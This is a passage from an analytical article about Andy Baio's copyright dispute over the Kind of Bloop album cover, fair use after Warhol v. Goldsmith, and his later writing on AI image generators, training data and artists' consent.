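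Hart pointed out that lawsuits are expensive for both parties, but Maisel may have been an exception. Gizmodo found an endorsement by him on his lawyers' website, where they said they took a percentage of any money they won and charged nothing if they won nothing. If they handled this case the same way, Maisel had much less to lose than Baio by continuing the dispute.

### The attacks on Maisel

Near the top of his post, Baio wrote that readers might have strong feelings but asked them not to harass Maisel "publicly or privately". He had already made the same request on Twitter and on Maisel's Facebook wall, and he closed the comments on the post.

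Some people ignored him. According to Menuez, Facebook took Maisel's page down after a flood of abuse, including a message hoping that he would die of cancer. An anonymous writer in Hyperallergic, an online art magazine, wrote that a friend had paid street artists to put a blown-up copy of the pixel art on Maisel's building. Several bloggers dwelt on Maisel's wealth. The Click quotes one who accused him of extortion and put the value of his home at $30–50 million, and Gizmodo reported how many rooms it had.

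Menuez blamed Baio as well as his supporters, and accused him of promoting an agenda that maligned a first-rate artist. Baio's text doesn't support this accusation. He quotes Maisel's lawyer to explain Maisel's objection, and he asks readers for restraint before he tells the story. But he does present a hobbyist who lost a lot of money to a famous man, and he had a large readership. He evidently saw that the story could turn readers against Maisel, since he started with the warning.

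### Was it the wrong lesson?

Aufderheide, a professor at American University who co-wrote *Reclaiming Fair Use*, sided with Baio about the settlement. She called what had happened to him "creepy" and high statutory damages "a blight upon copyright law". But in *Fair Use Fearmongering, from Friends?*, first published in April 2013, she objected to what he told other artists afterwards. In a talk that year, he had warned them that "fair use will not save you" and that fair use was not a law.

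Aufderheide replied that fair use is section 107 of the Copyright Act, and that people rely on it every day in newspapers, student essays and broadcasts, and almost nobody sues them. She gave the example of the director Kirby Dick, who used 134 film clips from every major studio without permission in *This Film Is Not Yet Rated*. He hoped to include a cease-and-desist letter among the DVD extras but never received one. In her view, Baio had generalised from an unusual case, and the fear he spread could lead artists to censor themselves, which would do more damage than the lawsuits.

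Baio did not reply to Aufderheide on that page, but part of an answer is in his 2011 post, where he wrote that anyone can file a lawsuit and that a defence is expensive however strong the case. Aufderheide accepted this, and compared the risk of a lawsuit to the risk that a dinner guest might choke and sue the host. She was mostly concerned with how often such claims arise, and he with what happens to somebody who receives one. She is right that a rare event is a poor guide to everyday decisions. But most hosts have insurance, while an artist who makes an album in the evenings usually has none against copyright claims.

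### The cover after *Warhol v. Goldsmith*

Because Baio settled, no court ruled on the *Kind of Bloop* cover. The closest guide is the Supreme Court's decision in *Andy Warhol Foundation for the Visual Arts, Inc. v. Goldsmith* (2023), another dispute about an artist's version of a photograph of a musician. After the photographer, Lynn Goldsmith, lost in the district court, Maisel published *Lynn Goldsmith's Fight Is Your Fight* on his website, asking for donations towards her costs and saying that he had given money himself.

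In 1984 Goldsmith had licensed a portrait of the singer Prince to *Vanity Fair* for $400, so that an artist could use it once as the basis for an illustration. Andy Warhol made the illustration and 15 other works from the same photograph. When Prince died in 2016, the Warhol Foundation licensed one of them, *Orange Prince*, to the publisher Condé Nast for the cover of a commemorative magazine. The foundation received $10,000, and Goldsmith received nothing.

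The Court held, seven to two, that the first fair use factor, the purpose and character of the use, favoured Goldsmith. Both pictures were portraits of Prince that magazines used to illustrate stories about him, and the foundation's use was commercial. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that when an original and a copy have much the same purpose and the copy is commercial, the first factor will probably count against fair use unless the copier has some other justification.

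This badly weakens Baio's main argument, which relied on new expression and meaning. The majority held that these are relevant but not enough, reasoning that fair use would otherwise override the owner's right to derivative works. In an example close to *Kind of Bloop*, it said that a commercial remix of Prince's "Purple Rain" would not win on the first factor just because it had a different aesthetic. Baio's stated intent would not help much either, because the Court looks at what a user does with a work, not what the user intended. Hart had argued in 2011 that purpose matters more than new expression, and the majority took much the same view.

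Baio's reading was still defensible. In a dissent joined by Chief Justice John Roberts, Justice Elena Kagan relied on the same phrase about "new expression, meaning, or message" and the same law review article by Judge Pierre Leval. She accused the majority of abandoning the Court's own test.

Baio can still argue that the cover comments on the photograph, and this is now his best argument on the first factor. The majority accepted that commenting on a work can be a good reason to borrow from it. Its example was Warhol's soup cans, which comment on a logo that everybody knows. The foundation never claimed that *Orange Prince* commented on Goldsmith's photograph, which was unpublished when she licensed it. Maisel's picture, by contrast, was already famous as the cover of *Kind of Blue*, and the pixel version makes little sense to anyone who doesn't recognise the original.

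In 2011, a reader of A Photo Editor suggested that Baio should have called the cover a parody, which is the clearest case of this kind of borrowing. That would be difficult to argue because Baio's own phrase, capturing the picture's "artistic essence", sounds more like a tribute than a comment. The Court also said that copying is not justified just because it helps convey a new message. A judge could reasonably rule either way, but Baio would have the harder case to make.

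The ruling leaves Baio's other arguments largely unaffected, because the Warhol Foundation had not challenged the appeals court's findings on the other three factors and the Supreme Court did not examine them. Baio could still argue that Maisel had published the photograph long before and that the pixel art did not compete with it. The facts on competition favor him more than they favored the foundation, since Goldsmith was selling portraits of Prince to the same kind of magazine, while Maisel did not want to license pixel art to anyone. However, the appeals court also considered the market for licensing photographs to other artists, which would help Maisel if he could persuade a judge that he might one day have changed his mind.

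The justices also limited their decision to one use of Warhol's portrait, the licence to Condé Nast. In a concurring opinion, Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that showing the portrait in a nonprofit museum, or in a book about twentieth-century art, might well be fair use. Likewise, the pixel art could infringe copyright as the cover of an album for sale but be fair use in Baio's article about the dispute, where he showed it beside the original.

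The Warhol case also supports his complaint that fair use is too unpredictable for artists to rely on. In 2019 the district court found that Warhol's works were fair use. In 2021 the appeals court decided all four factors the other way. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled on one of those factors, with two justices dissenting.

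## What Baio wrote about copying after the settlement, from remixes to AI

In December 2011, six months after he disclosed the settlement, Baio published a post called "No Copyright Intended". People used to write that phrase under their YouTube clips, believing it protected them. By his count, nearly half a million videos carried it or some variation. Giving credit or making no money does not by itself make copying lawful, though many uploaders thought either was enough. Gruber quoted the post's main comparison, "Remix culture is the new Prohibition".

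In early 2013, Baio developed the comparison in a half-hour talk, "The New Prohibition", for the Portland branch of CreativeMornings, a morning lecture series. Sauers (2013), in *andy biao welcome to the new prohibition*, dates the talk to January, while AIGA Portland, the local branch of a designers' association, treats it as part of the March programme.

He argued that all artists build on work they love, and that the lone inventor struck by an idea is a myth. He said anyone could now get hold of films and songs and publish a new version instantly. According to the talk's summary in Baio's *Cut, copy, paste*, the law had not caught up and was "effectively criminalizing the creativity of millions". His examples were cover songs on YouTube, fan fiction, mashups and supercuts, all of which he said violate copyright.

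That goes too far. Some supercuts and fan stories are probably fair use, as Baio believed his own album cover was, and most infringement in the United States is a civil matter, not a crime. He has a better case for the narrower claim that people do these things every day without knowing whether they are legal, and that copyright owners were getting better tools for finding them.

### The first post on image generators

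In the summer of 2022, Baio got access to DALL·E 2, an OpenAI system that generates images from written descriptions, and used it to make pictures of slugs getting married at sunset. He loved it, but he also wrote that he had "never felt so conflicted using an emerging technology". OpenAI had trained the system on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the web without asking the people who made them.

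His post, "Opening the Pandora's Box of AI Art", came out in August, days after Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download, run and modify. Baio asked whether it was ethical to train on copyrighted work without permission or credit, to let people generate pictures in a working artist's style without paying the artist, and to charge for the service. He wrote that training might be fair use, but that only a judge could decide that.

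Baio was blunter about a common defence of these systems, that a model learns from pictures just as a painter does. He called this "completely absurd", because a model takes in features from hundreds of millions of images and can produce thousands of new ones every minute. Both are differences of scale. A defender could reply that copyright has never limited how many pictures a painter may study or how fast a painter may work, but scale matters a great deal to the effect on the market. Baio expected demand for stock photographs and commissioned illustration to fall.

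Baio wanted the companies to let artists opt out of future training, find ways to help those who chose to take part, and do more to prevent abuse. He didn't ask them to get permission first, although he thought these systems probably wouldn't exist if the companies had needed it.

### Searching 12 million captions

Artists could not easily find out whether a model had been trained on their work. OpenAI had not published its training data. Stability AI had been open about the data used to train Stable Diffusion, but the files were far too large for most people to download or search. Baio asked the programmer Simon Willison to help him make part of that data searchable.

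The data came from LAION, a German nonprofit that publishes very large lists of web images with their captions. Stable Diffusion first trained on 2.3 billion images with English captions. Its last three versions trained on about 600 million of these, which LAION's software had selected partly for their predicted beauty. Even that was too much to host cheaply, so Baio and Willison used a smaller LAION list of images with higher beauty scores. It had 12,096,835 entries (Willison, 2022, *Exploring the training data behind Stable Diffusion*), about 0.5% of the original 2.3 billion.

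Willison built the search engine and counted the images from each website. Baio supplied lists of more than 1,800 artists, nearly 2,000 famous people and 600 fictional characters, and they counted the captions that contained each name.

| | Among the highest counts | Lower than one might expect |
|---|---|---|
| Source sites | Pinterest, over 1 million; WordPress blogs, 819,000; Fine Art America, 698,000 | ArtStation, 6,292 |
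| Artists | Thomas Kinkade, 9,268 | James Gurney, 73; Greg Rutkowski, 15 |
| Characters | Captain Marvel, 4,993; Black Panther, 4,395 | Mickey Mouse, 520 |

Nearly half the images came from just 100 web domains. Only three of the 25 artists with the most images were alive. The count for Rutkowski, a fantasy painter, was the oddest because users constantly put his name in their prompts.

Baio thought the sample should represent the training data for the last three versions, apart from a bias towards attractive pictures. That bias could be large, since a filter for beauty may well have favoured Kinkade, who painted glowing cottages, and Fine Art America, which sells prints. Baio suspected that the filter had removed most of the pornography, because only 222 images had the top score for unsafe content. A low count for an artist doesn't prove that a model was trained on little of the artist's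 work, because the count covers only a small part of the data and misses any picture whose caption leaves out the name.

The study still gave journalists something specific to report. Willison says articles mentioning it appeared on the front pages of the *New York Times* and *Washington Post* websites on the same day. His post has carried a notice since 20 December 2023 that the search tool is no longer available. He gives no reason, but it is probably because Stanford researchers reported that day that a larger LAION dataset included links to child sexual abuse images, and LAION withdrew its data.

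### Data laundering

At the end of September 2022, Meta announced Make-A-Video, which generates short clips from written descriptions. Part of its training data was a collection of more than ten million clips that University of Oxford researchers had taken from the stock agency Shutterstock, watermarks included. Baio responded with a post called "AI Data Laundering". The title is his term for companies' commercial use of data and models that universities or nonprofits assembled under non-commercial terms. His argument has five steps:

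1. A university or nonprofit collects the data, and sometimes trains the model too. LAION compiled the lists for Stable Diffusion, and a research group at a Munich university developed the model.
2. A company often pays for the work. Stability AI funded much of LAION's computing and donated computing time to the Munich group.
3. Non-commercial research has a better chance of counting as fair use, so artists would find it harder to sue the researchers.
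4. The researchers release the results, and the company builds a product with them.
5. The company makes the money, while complaints about copyright and privacy go to the researchers.

Researchers at the University of Washington had used millions of Flickr photographs, including some of Baio's own, to build MegaFace, a dataset for testing facial recognition. Technology companies then used the dataset for their own systems.

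The first two steps are well documented, but the legal step is less secure. LAION's lists contain links, not pictures, so anyone who trains a model on them has to download the pictures, which makes new copies. US courts also judge each use separately, as the Supreme Court did in the Warhol case, so a good defence for a researcher doesn't automatically protect a company. Despite the arrangement, three artists sued Stability AI and two other companies in January 2023, and a judge let their main copyright claims proceed the following year.

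Robert Kneschke, a German photographer, sued the nonprofit itself, LAION, in Hamburg for downloading one of his pictures to check it against its caption. In September 2024 the court ruled for LAION under a German copyright exception for scientific research. The exception applied even though companies also used the dataset, and Kneschke had not shown that a company had the kind of control over LAION that would have ruled it out. This is close to the outcome Baio had worried about.

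But a higher court upheld the decision in December 2025, partly on another ground: an exception that also covers commercial data mining unless the owner has opted out in a machine-readable form. A company that had made the same copy could also have relied on that exception. However, the case was about compiling a dataset and did not settle whether training a model on the pictures is lawful.

In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled in cases against companies that had done the copying themselves. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, William Alsup held that training language models on books was fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors who sued had offered too little evidence of harm to the market for their books, but he warned that such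 copying will often be illegal.

The two judges also disagreed about a version of the comparison Baio had called absurd. Alsup likened the authors' complaint to an objection to teaching schoolchildren to write well. Chhabria answered that teaching children is nothing like making a product that lets one person generate countless competing works, which is much the same as Baio's point about scale.

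In September 2026, a federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, ruled against ROSS Intelligence, a legal search company that had used case summaries from the legal database Westlaw to train a competing tool. The court held that this was not fair use, even though ROSS had paid a contractor to prepare much of its training material. The court distinguished the tool from generative AI, as The Rio Times noted in a survey of the American cases that November.

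Companies don't seem to have needed nonprofits for legal protection. Anthropic and Meta won on training without that protection, and Anthropic's trouble came from where it got the books. Nobody could have known this in 2022, and a cautious company might well have wanted the protection. Baio's complaint about accountability holds up better than his legal theory, because an artist who objects to the use of a picture still has to work out whether the collector, the trainer or the seller is responsible.

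### Hollie Mengert and Ogbogu Kalu

In *Invasive Diffusion*, published in November 2022, Baio (2022) interviewed Hollie Mengert, a Los Angeles illustrator who had discovered that a stranger had used 32 images to make an AI model of her style. He also interviewed the model's creator, Ogbogu Kalu, an engineering student in Canada.

Kalu had used fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. In August, Google researchers had announced DreamBooth, a fine-tuning method that needed as few as three to five images. They withheld the code because people might use it to deceive others, but an engineer at Amazon's cloud division published a version 11 days later. Baio tried it on 30 photographs of himself. It took about 20 minutes and cost 40 cents, and he had great fun making images of himself as a Viking and a Muppet.

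Kalu's model took two and a half hours to train and cost less than $2. He had never heard of Mengert before he helped another Reddit user who was trying to imitate her work. He wanted to make comic books, which would have taken him years to draw alone. He released the model for anyone to use, and people could get Mengert's style by typing her name.

Mengert told Baio that it felt invasive, and that she would have refused if Kalu had asked. She couldn't have agreed for all the drawings anyway, since clients such as Disney and Penguin Random House owned some of them. She also thought the imitation was poor, because it picked up her colours and brush textures but not the expressions and characters that she considered her real work. She was most bothered that her name was on it.

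Kalu thought the model was legal because nobody can copyright a style, training was probably fair use, and Stable Diffusion could not be storing its training images, since more than 100 terabytes of them had gone into a 4-gigabyte model. He is right about style, but the ratio describes the original model and is little evidence of what a model might retain from repeated training on 32 drawings. When Baio asked whether artists should have a say, Kalu weakened his own fair use argument by admitting that this case was different because it "directly uses the work of the artists themselves to replace them". Replacing the original in its market is one of the factors that weigh most heavily against fair use.

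After Baio told him about Mengert's reaction, Kalu took her name off the model within minutes and added a note that she was not involved. The model stayed online. Two days later, Kalu released another, trained on 40 images by the comic book artist James Daly III.

Baio wrote that most conversations about the technology left out consent. Mengert's case shows why copyright is a poor way to protect consent. Disney could have objected to the use of drawings it owned, regardless of what she wanted, but she had no copyright in the style that people were imitating.

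### Will Smith's real fans

Baio's next major subject in AI was a video that people thought used more AI than it did. In August 2025, viewers accused the rapper and actor Will Smith of filling a concert video with computer-generated fans. The faces were smeared, some hands had too many fingers, and the writing on some signs was nonsense.

Baio compared the video with other material from Smith's European tour and concluded that the crowds were real. He believed the footage had been altered "on two levels" (quoted in Dan, 2025, *Will Smith’s concert crowds are real, but AI is blurring the lines*). Smith's team had used AI to turn professional photographs of the audience into short moving clips. YouTube's processing then made the result look worse, which Willison (2025) attributes to the site's compression experiments. YouTube denied using generative AI or upscaling but admitted to using "machine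 learning", according to Boing Boing's *ai whether you ask for it or not just ask will smith* (2025).

Smith's team had not publicly explained how it made the video when Veltman (2025) covered the story for NPR that October. Kyt Janae, an artist and researcher who reviewed the footage for NPR, also found both real people and AI-made images. This finding supports Baio's account of the clips, though not necessarily his account of YouTube's role.

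Much of the mockery was about a couple holding a sign that said one of Smith's songs had helped someone survive cancer. Baio found them through Instagram. In his *Interviewing the couple in the Will Smith AI crowd video* (2025), the man, Patric, said he and his girlfriend, Géraldine, had been at the festival in Bern and that the sign was hers. He said the song had given her hope during her treatment.

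Baio thought that AI had dehumanised two of Smith's biggest fans. Patric was more forgiving. They had not noticed at first that the clip was artificial, and they were honoured to be in it. The press coverage saddened them because it focused on the technology and ignored the story behind the sign. Unlike Mengert, they didn't object to what somebody had made from their image.

Baio published no other full-length post on AI between that interview and June 2026, but he kept linking to others' work on it. Baio (2026) agreed with the writer Ted Chiang about whether language models are currently conscious, but added that Chiang was "more certain about the future than I am". He also linked to reports that AI bots made up most web traffic and that more than 340 local news outlets were blocking the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library of old web pages, because they feared it would be used for AI training.

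### Borrowing and consent

In 2011 Baio defended the *Kind of Bloop* cover although Maisel had not consented to it. By 2022 he was writing about consent with much more sympathy for the artist who hadn't given it.

Baio points to scale as the difference. The album cover copied one photograph, for a run of 300. An image generator draws on the work of a huge number of people, and companies charge for what it produces. This easily distinguishes *Kind of Bloop* from DALL·E 2, but less easily from the work of Kalu, a hobbyist who spent less than $2, gave the result away and wanted to make comics. Kalu resembles the people Baio defended in "The New Prohibition".

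Whether copying hurts an artist's income explains Baio's two positions better than whether the artist consented. He thought the cover had cost Maisel nothing, but he expected image generators to take paid work from illustrators. By that test, the album cover is acceptable and Kalu's model may not be. But by the same test, an artist who loses no money has no complaint, and Mengert objected mainly to the use of her name.

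Baio has not settled on a rule that would cover all these cases. The opt-out he proposed in August 2022 would not have helped Mengert, because Kalu collected her drawings himself. Requiring permission for any large-scale copying would go further, but it would also have applied to Archive Team's rescue of Upcoming.
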